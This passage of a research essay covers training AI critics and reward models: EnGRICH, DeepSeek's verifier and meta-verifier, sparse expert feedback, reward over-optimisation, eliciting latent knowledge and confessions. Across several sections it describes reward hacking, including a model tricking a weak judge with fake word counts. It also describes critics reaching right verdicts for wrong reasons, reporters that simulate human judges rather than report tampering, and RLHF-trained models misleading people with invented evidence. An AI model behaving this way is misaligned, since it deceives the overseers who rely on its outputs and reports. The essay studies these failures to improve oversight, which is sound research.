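| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Critique matching with MetaRM | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH did better than verdict-only training on every benchmark with both models, by 1.3 to 6.4 percentage points. MetaRM made almost no difference in this comparison, which suggests that the 1.9-point gain in the original MetaRM experiment depends on the setting. The result doesn't refute that gain, because Li and colleagues used different starting models and less data.

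The ablations with Gemma3-12B show which parts of EnGRICH mattered. The last column uses the same kind of comparison with human critiques as before.

| Version | Average accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| No second attempt with hints | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| MetaCritic stops learning before the critic's training begins | 66.7% | 23.0% |
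| Keypoint-F1 and hints only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4% | 22.1% |

Rewarding Keypoint-F1 improved the critiques most. More surprisingly, the version in the fourth row was slightly less accurate than the critic trained on verdicts alone. Criteria that MetaCritic had learned only by imitating the human-derived lists did not help until MetaCritic adjusted them during the critic's training. For four fifths of the pairs, the human verdict was the only guide to that adjustment.

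### Does matching human reasons make a critique sound?

A human critique is one person's judgement, so rewarding a critic for matching it trains the critic to agree with people about reasons as well as verdicts. This stricter standard rules out many lucky guesses, but it may not reward the critic for finding flaws that the person overlooked.

The critique that named the fee and two invented faults had an F1 of 0.50 and earned no bonus. The result would have been the same if the two extra faults had been real ones that the human labeller had missed. Li and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit. Their mathematical guarantees concern agreement with the rankings they constructed, not with a true ranking of critiques.

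Two people can also prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Lai and colleagues accept that strict matching could penalise a valid alternative, but argue that this rarely happens because strong models seldom fail their check. This evidence is partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons, using human reviews where they existed, and judged whether other critiques matched them. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong reasons for only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, the lowest rate of any model compared. It may be the best critic, or its judgments may favour reasoning like its own.

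Still, training on human reasons seems to improve detection on problems where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Examples include the programming test above and JudgeBench, whose labels rest on verifiably correct answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter critic and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

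EnGRICH also helped on IFEval, which tests whether a chatbot follows instructions that can be checked objectively. A chatbot that followed 84.8% of the prompts before training followed 87.1% after training with an EnGRICH critic, but 83.7% after training with a verdict-only critic.

None of these tests isolates flaws that people consistently miss, so I wouldn't take the results as evidence that a critic can find them. More likely, people's reasons direct the critic towards checking facts and requirements, and it keeps doing so on problems where the facts are known.

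### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether the faults exist

A grader can instead judge whether the faults a critique reports are real, regardless of what a person would have written. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs and had a language model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

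The critic, which DeepSeek calls a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives one of the same three scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a format reward that is 1 when the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Three possible scores are only slightly harder to guess than two. A verifier that always answered 0.5 would never earn less than half the full reward.

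The formula has the same loophole as verdict-only training. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives the proof a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if it misses the division and flags a correct step instead.

To close the loophole, the mathematicians also scored a sample of the verifier's reports. They judged whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the verifier's score, again using 0, 0.5 and 1. DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these judgements. The verifier's reward then became

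R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the report. In the example, the verifier that invents a fault now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 if the meta-verifier notices, while the one that points out the division still earns 1.

These judgements resemble the helpfulness labels that Saunders and colleagues collected. But the formula still includes the expert's score for the proof. If an expert wrongly gave a proof a score of 1 and the verifier correctly gave it 0, R_score would be 0 and the verifier would receive no reward, however good its report.

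With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were as accurate as before, so the scores alone could not have revealed the improvement. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures and had also supplied the training reward. Some of the gain could come from reports that satisfy the meta-verifier without being more truthful. Expert ratings of the reports before and after would have been better evidence.

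### Rewarding a prover for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a prover, a model that writes proofs. At first, the prover made a poor critic of its own work. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

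R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

Here R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which multiplies R_score, now comparing the prover's score for itself with the verifier's, by the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. If the format is right and the meta-verifier gives full marks, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
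|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that cannot solve a problem earns more by reporting that its proof is flawed than by claiming that it is correct. It earns still more by finding and fixing the mistake before submitting the proof, since a correct proof earns much more than an accurate report of a flawed one. However, the reward measures the accuracy of the prover's self-assessment only against the verifier's score. If the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a prover that also misses the flaw earns the full reward, while one that correctly scores its own proof 0 earns less.

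As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert labels took longer to collect. DeepSeek replaced the experts with a procedure that runs the verifier many times on each proof. Whenever a run reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the report counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no run finds a valid fault, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

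In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

Experts graded the finished system's contest proofs. For each problem, the prover started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 assessments or 16 rounds had passed. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

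The proofs that the experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 checks, and the prover usually identified the real faults in its attempts at problems it failed to solve. These results are much better evidence that the system can detect errors than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. DeepSeek reports no contest results for a prover trained without the meta-verifier, so it is unclear how much of that ability came from checking the critiques.

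## How far a few expert judgements can go

DeepSeek could phase out its experts because repeated checks of a proof tend to converge on its real faults. Nobody has an equally dependable procedure for judging a short story or a research plan, so developers have to keep consulting experts, who have time to judge only a tiny share of what the model writes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much such sparse feedback can achieve. They used stronger language models in place of human experts. These models are fairly consistent judges and never tire, so people may be harder to learn from.

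### The loop

During training, a cheap critic scores everything the base model writes. Ye and Benton call this critic the proxy, because its scores stand in for the expert's. Their loop works as follows:

1. Train the base model by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores.
2. From time to time, have the expert score a small sample of the new outputs. Stop when the expert's scores fall.
3. Collect fresh written assessments from the expert.
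4. Use them to update the proxy.
5. Resume training.

They tried this on two tasks. In both, the proxy started as a copy of the base model, so it was much weaker than the expert.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a topic of one to five words | Write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment on an AI alignment proposal |
| Base model and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
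| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Questions for training and testing | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |
| Gain when the expert scores everything | 39 points | 18 points |

The expert wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score and then gave one from 0 to 100. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points.

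The last row of the table comes from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. No human expert could supply that many, but the result gives an upper reference point for the other methods. Ye and Benton report how much of this gain each method achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score after expert training − starting score)

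A story writer that improves by 31 of the possible 39 points has recovered about 80% of the gap. Since the expert supplies every score in the formula, 100% means that the expert liked the stories as much as if it had graded every story during training. The percentage doesn't measure whether the expert's judgements were right. Even when trained on the expert's own scores, the model eventually kept producing much the same output, and Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop the run.

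### What each method recovered

| How the developer uses expert feedback | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop; the proxy stays as it is | 8% | 39% |
| To write a rubric for the proxy | About 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| To fine-tune the proxy, smaller budgets | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
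| To fine-tune the proxy, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A rubric is a list of criteria with instructions for awarding points on each. Opus wrote the rubrics after comparing its own assessments of ten outputs with the proxy's assessments of the same outputs. The team generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics, measured how well the proxy agreed with the expert when using each, and combined the best three. With the combined rubric, the proxy did much better on stories than it did without one. It did slightly worse on research plans, perhaps because Haiku's assessments already reflected most of what a rubric could add. For research plans, the "30 times fewer" in the table is therefore a reduction relative to a result that a developer could have matched without a rubric.

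Further rounds of rubric-writing did not help much in either setting. After the first round of training, the proxy gave most stories close to full marks, and a new rubric did little to spread the scores out again. Showing the proxy five complete expert assessments as examples was even less effective. The team could find sets of examples that produced high agreement at the start, but the base model exploited them faster than it exploited rubrics. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap but required about 5,000 expert judgements. The same approach did not help with research plans.

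The team fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the critique, the deliberation and the score. For stories, the smallest budget was 3,000 assessments at the start and another 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The largest was 20,000 at the start and another 10,000 after every 800 steps. These proxies remained reliable enough that the team updated them on a fixed schedule instead of watching for a fall in the expert's scores.

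The initial batch has to be large because, in the story setting, fine-tuning on too few assessments lowered the proxy's agreement with the expert before more data raised it. Even "sparse" feedback can therefore take a lot of time. If a person needed ten minutes per story, the 3,000 assessments in the smallest initial batch would take 500 hours.

### Why scores alone failed

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's number, using as many expert judgements as their largest fine-tuning run used. Each update brought the proxy back into close agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the base model then over-optimised against it within 200 steps.

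A likely reason is that a score doesn't show why a story received it. Suppose the better stories in a batch happen to be longer and have more dialogue. A proxy that learns only from scores can use length and dialogue to predict them, and its predictions will be good until the base model starts writing very long stories full of dialogue. A written assessment also gives the reason for a score, for example that the story's ending followed from its opening, and that reason still applies when the stories change. Critics trained only on verdicts have much the same weakness as proxies trained only on scores.

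However, the proxies differed in more than what they learned from. The scores-only proxy output a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment before scoring. Some of the others' robustness may therefore come from reasoning about each story. To separate the two effects, a developer could let a proxy write assessments but reward it only for matching the expert's number.

Another experiment suggests that most of the useful information is in the expert's written critique. Ye and Benton showed the proxy the critique without the score and had it write its own assessment. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the proxy on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the full assessments with the same amount of data. If the result holds for human experts, they could skip the scoring, which many of them would find the least natural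 part of the job.

### A problem with a long history

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for up to 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised GPT-3 models against those smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

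For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and β how quickly that usefulness declines as d grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

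Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the proxy judging answers unlike those it was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

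The models in that study are very old, but the pattern still appears with current methods. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In a second experiment, on science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

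Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no criterion was rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised scores by up to seven points. The best score reached during training rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8% on science and from 31.2% to 31.5% on medicine. The method would therefore mainly help developers who can't check scores often enough to stop training at the peak.

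### Estimating the effect of a proxy before training

A developer would like to know whether a proxy is good enough before spending a training run on it. Ye and Benton derive an estimate from the probabilities that reinforcement learning changes. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x. The expert's average score is then

J = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x) · R_expert(x, y) ]

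Only the probabilities change in training, so a change Δπ in them changes the average by

ΔJ = E_x[ Σ_y Δπ(y|x) · R_expert(x, y) ]

An answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the average score of the model's answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If η is the size of the step, then approximately

Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A_proxy(x, y)

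Putting this into the previous line gives

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R_expert · A_proxy]

The expert's score should therefore rise whenever the expert's scores are, on average, positively correlated with the proxy's advantages. Using the expert's advantages in place of its scores gives the same result, because the proxy's advantages average zero for each question.

Take four answers to one question, all equally likely at first, and two possible proxies:

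| Answer | Expert advantage | Close proxy | Loose proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| D | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Correlation with the expert | | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Predicted change in the expert's score | | 2η | 0.25η |

For the close proxy, all four products are 2, so their average is 2. For the loose proxy, they are −2, 1, −2 and 4, which average 0.25. Both proxies should improve the model, but the close one should improve it eight times as fast.

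The size of the proxy's advantages matters as well as their order. A proxy that gave the four answers 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 would correlate perfectly with the expert, but its predicted change is also only 0.25η. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this: however accurately a reward model ranks answers, training is slow if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the base model is likely to produce. A reward model can also give clearly different scores to one base model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so its quality depends on which model it trains.

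Many training algorithms, including the one Ye and Benton used for stories, rescale the scores for each question, which removes a uniform difference in size. But rescaling doesn't fix a proxy that gives nearly every story full marks, because it magnifies whatever noise remains in the scores.

### Why the agreement fades

The estimate holds for one small step. Suppose training repeats that step with η = 0.01 and the loose proxy from the table. The model soon writes mostly answers B and C, which this proxy scores highest. The proxy scores C above B, but the expert scores B above C, so they disagree completely on the answers the model now gives. The average expert score rises very slightly for about a dozen steps, drops below its starting value after about two dozen, and then falls towards −1 as the model settles on C.

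The close proxy only delays the problem. The expert's average score climbs to about 1.15 and then falls back to 1, because the model ends up always giving answer B, although A is worth 2. The initial correlation of 0.8 was measured across all four answers, including two bad ones that were easy to identify. Once the model has stopped giving those, only the harder comparison between A and B remains, and the proxy scores B higher.

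Real training is harder than this example because the base model also starts producing new kinds of output. Ye and Benton compared their estimate with actual runs and found it much too optimistic. It overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even where the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that scores can fall more suddenly than they rise, since a model that starts to ramble or make things up can spoil every story at once. In one run, the expert's scores dropped sharply around step 700, when the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

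The clearest evidence that early agreement can mislead comes from an experiment that restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B, using proxies saved after the first, second and third rounds of feedback. On the original model's stories, all three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred training steps, the two later proxies agreed with the expert consistently better, and they recovered the whole gap while the first-round proxy did not. The later proxies had learned from more assessments in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh feedback from that of extra feedback. It does show that a developer could not have identified the better proxies by testing them on the starting model's outputs.

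Initial agreement is still a reasonable way to choose between similar proxies. Among rubrics made in the same way, those with higher initial agreement usually led to better stories. But initial agreement is a poor predictor of how long a proxy will stay useful.

### The cost of monitoring

Measuring agreement uses up the expert judgements that a developer is trying to save. Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement took about 1,000 of them. Two rubrics written in the same way could differ in their correlation with the expert by around 0.1, and a small sample can't reliably detect that difference. If judgements were independent and the true correlation were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.075 with 100 judgements and 0.024 with 1,000. Judgements of several stories on the same topic are not independent, so the real errors are probably larger.

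This explains why the rubric method used most of its expert assessments for measurement rather than for writing rubrics. Writing a rubric took ten assessments. Choosing between the candidate rubrics took 800 for stories and 960 for research plans, although the team reused earlier judgements where it could. Every 50 training steps, the team used about 100 more to check whether the expert's scores had fallen. The whole run on stories took about 3,000.

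Developers still have to check for over-optimisation because it is hard to reverse, so Ye and Benton looked for it every 50 steps. The point at which it began also varied a lot between runs, so one run's stopping point is a poor guide to the next. Yang and colleagues had a similar constraint even though both of their judges were models. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the weaker one, which was too expensive to use for every answer.

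### More labels or more rounds

If a developer can afford more judgements, collecting them all before training seems to bring steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analysed how much M pairwise comparisons can improve a model. In their simplified setting, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no method can gain more than

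σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. When the number of comparisons, M, is large, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm, which raises the gain by only about 41%.

The formula also shows how strongly to optimise. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model cannot raise the ceiling, and may well do harm if the proxy is imperfect. K should therefore grow with log M.

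Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the best scores closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the general flattening.

Their analysis covers comparisons whose selection doesn't depend on earlier results. Ye and Benton's loop collects written feedback on outputs that the base model has only just learned to produce, so this ceiling doesn't apply to it. Gao and colleagues had already estimated how much such rounds might help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds and retrains the reward model before each, the gold score should rise by an extra β · d · log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

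In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the base model from its original state each round was safest. When training continued from the previous round's model instead, a badly over-optimised model often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

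Ye and Benton mostly continued training from the latest model, and fine-tuning still recovered the full gap. Their proxies were far larger than Wolf and colleagues' and learned from written assessments, so the base model may never have gone wrong badly enough to need a restart.

### Choosing which outputs to judge

To get more from a few expert judgements, Ye and Benton tried two ways of choosing outputs for the expert's feedback, but neither led to better agreement than random choice. One picked the stories on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most. The other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most, which first required expert scores for the whole pool of about 100. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same stories than between the selection methods. Ye and Benton tested selection only for rubrics and examples, which can use five or ten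 assessments at a time, and not for fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for pairwise preferences in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on labels from AI judges. Their selection method picked questions on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers that the model rated far apart. It brought negligible gains over random pairs and made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes fell sharply after training on random pairs.

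The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both a reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 choices. The Gemma model wrote 16 answers to each question. The team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicted which answer the judge would choose, and asked the judge to choose between the pair where those predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000.

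Part of that tenfold saving comes from the constant updates, which did much better than ordinary training even with random pairs. The judge was again a reward model, and it also decided which system won. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation from these results.

The selection methods avoid comparisons between answers that say the same thing, which helps reconcile the findings. In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least predicted variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those teaches a reward model almost nothing. The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection will sometimes waste a comparison on a pair like the first. A written assessment of a whole story is rarely so uninformative, which may be why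 Ye and Benton lost nothing by choosing at random.

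## Errors the critic shares with its judge or with the base model

Ye and Benton's experiments treated the expert as right by definition. Real experts make mistakes, and a critic that learns from an expert may make the same ones. A critic can also share errors with the base model, most obviously when one model does both tasks. Shared errors are hard to find because developers usually look for mistakes where the critic and someone else disagree.

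### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the best-known form of the first risk. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of cameras, locks and other machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show if a plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some plans that look just as good on video swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers want that information, so they add a second part, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

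They train the reporter on questions that people have answered, and two very different reporters would do well. A direct translator reports the diamond's location as the predictor represents it. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

A critic can learn either behaviour. Suppose a language model has read the whole lease, including the annex, but the labeller never reads annexes.

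| Flaw in the answer | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the fee in clause 14, and the labeller notices | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| Omits a fee in the annex, and the labeller doesn't notice | Sound | Flawed | Sound |
| Omits a fee in the annex, and nobody labels the answer | None | Flawed | Sound |

Cases like the first don't distinguish between the two critics. In cases like the second, training counts the direct translator as wrong and pushes the critic towards simulating the labeller. A developer could try to remove all cases like the second and keep only labels that are certainly right. Both critics would then fit the labels perfectly, and the data wouldn't determine how the trained critic handles the third case.

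Removing the mistaken labels is also very hard. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, it might have to be as low as one in a billion. The labellers who missed most of the planted flaws in OpenAI's summaries had error rates far above both figures. One proposed remedy is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, so that they withhold doubtful labels. The critic would help only if it raised its doubts honestly, which is the behaviour the developer was trying to produce.

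They also consider a remedy that resembles CriticGPT's planted bugs. A person operates the building's machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that predicts what the watchers would say now gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could still fit every label by predicting what an extremely thorough person would say, who checks for each of the hundred software weaknesses that a human operator might exploit. It would then miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to any human. Similarly, planted errors can teach a critic to find what one labeller overlooks, but they don't ensure that it reports flaws nobody would know how to plant.

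### Whether honesty is easier to learn

Even if the labels fit both reporters, training may still favour the honest one. Paul Christiano's blog post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope that models will naturally learn to answer honestly. Many of the more optimistic machine-learning researchers he had talked to expected something like this. A human simulator needs a complete model of how a person reasons and has to run it for every question. A direct translator, which is the honest reporter, only has to match the words in the question to the model's internal quantities, and it can reuse conclusions the model has already reached. If training tends to find simple and quick solutions, it should find the translator.

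This argument becomes weaker as models grow. A human simulator can stay the same size because human reasoning doesn't get more complicated, but a translator may have to grow as the model's representation of the world becomes less like a person's. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics. Counting the people in a room from such a description could take more machinery than predicting what a person would say. Christiano's post adds that a model may already need to predict people for its main task and can reuse that ability. This seems especially relevant to language models, which are first trained to continue text that people wrote.

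Developers could try to strengthen the preference for honesty, for instance by penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, or they could compare answers across similar cases. If a reporter mentions tampering when it is obvious on video but not in an almost identical case where it is hidden, the reporter is probably predicting what a viewer would believe. Christiano and colleagues found a possible way around every method they considered, although they thought some were promising. Later proposals had similar problems. For example, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the video alone. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the stories that fit the video.

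These are worst-case arguments. Each counterexample describes how a method could fail but gives no estimate of how likely that failure is with a real language model. Christiano put the chance that some method works in every case at perhaps 50%.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a newer version of the optimistic reply, along with an experiment, in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*. They describe how OpenAI trains a model to follow its answer with a confession, a kind of self-critique that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. They argue that telling the truth is easier than keeping up a lie. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher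 expected reward. Even if a dishonest confession would also succeed half the time, an honest one has a higher expected reward as long as the grader can verify it more than half the time.

To test this, they deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the sentence's real length. During training, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule. But the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%, even though the same judge graded them.

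This is encouraging for critics, because the judge's weakness harmed the answers but not the self-criticism. But even a poor judge can confirm that a sentence has the wrong number of words once someone points out the error. The diamond example concerns faults that people would still misjudge after having them pointed out, and this experiment didn't include any.

### Training answers that people approve

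A critic that simulates its judge shares errors the judge already makes. Training can also create new ones, if a model learns to write things that people wrongly accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks where they knew the correct answers. (They are a different team from the Wen and colleagues who tested critiques of critiques.)

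In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). The first task used Llama 2 and the second used DeepSeek-Coder, both small models with 7 billion parameters.

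The team trained them by reinforcement learning on three rewards. For the questions, it used one reward model trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the team watched people check code and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so it set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

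People then judged work the models had produced before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
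|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there must come from its wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from a change in which problems it failed.

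The trained models selected or invented favourable evidence and built arguments that were consistent but false. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. When the team trained on correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

### The dispute over those results

Other researchers later inspected the code and concluded that problems in the setup might explain much of the effect. On the question-answering task, the reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine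 the answer. A model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except persuasion if its reward model can't recognise that answer either. The published paper mentioned neither restriction.

The programming task had milder problems. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that was hard to check.

The researchers re-ran one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. Here is what they found in three versions of it:

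| Setup | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Original code | The reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full passages | The reward rose and accuracy went from 49% to 72% |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, passages missing or cut short | Accuracy stayed close to chance, but did not fall as the reward rose |

The second row reverses the original result, but its setup differs from the first row's in several ways. The base model was newer, because Llama 2 cannot read texts long enough for the experiment. The new prompts also told the model to reason before answering. Comparing the second and third rows shows that access to the passage greatly affected accuracy. But the missing passage alone didn't produce the original pattern, because the pattern disappeared in the third row, where the passage was still missing. Either the newer model or the new prompts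 must have contributed, and the researchers lacked the computing budget to find out which.

They also did not have people judge the new models' answers, and they did not revisit the other two settings. For programming, they said they would be somewhat surprised if the problems they found accounted for most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaw in the reward was deliberate. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with too little time to check a long text, and they noted that popular training software often cuts texts short. They said they had never instructed the model to deceive people, given it examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving them. They accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable, but still described the effect that way.

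The human results still stand after the re-examination. People did accept more wrong answers from models trained with a reward model that wasn't given the passage. The re-examination seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect, at least for the questions, because a developer would normally give the reward model the passage. But the narrower result matters for sparse feedback, where judges often lack time or information. A labeller who never opens the annex is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage.

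The study trained models to answer rather than to criticise, but a critic rewarded for human acceptance has a similar incentive to be convincing. Its claims are usually narrower, though, and a reader with the lease open can check clause 14 in less than three minutes. We therefore can't tell from this study how far its result applies to critics.

### Models that side with the grader

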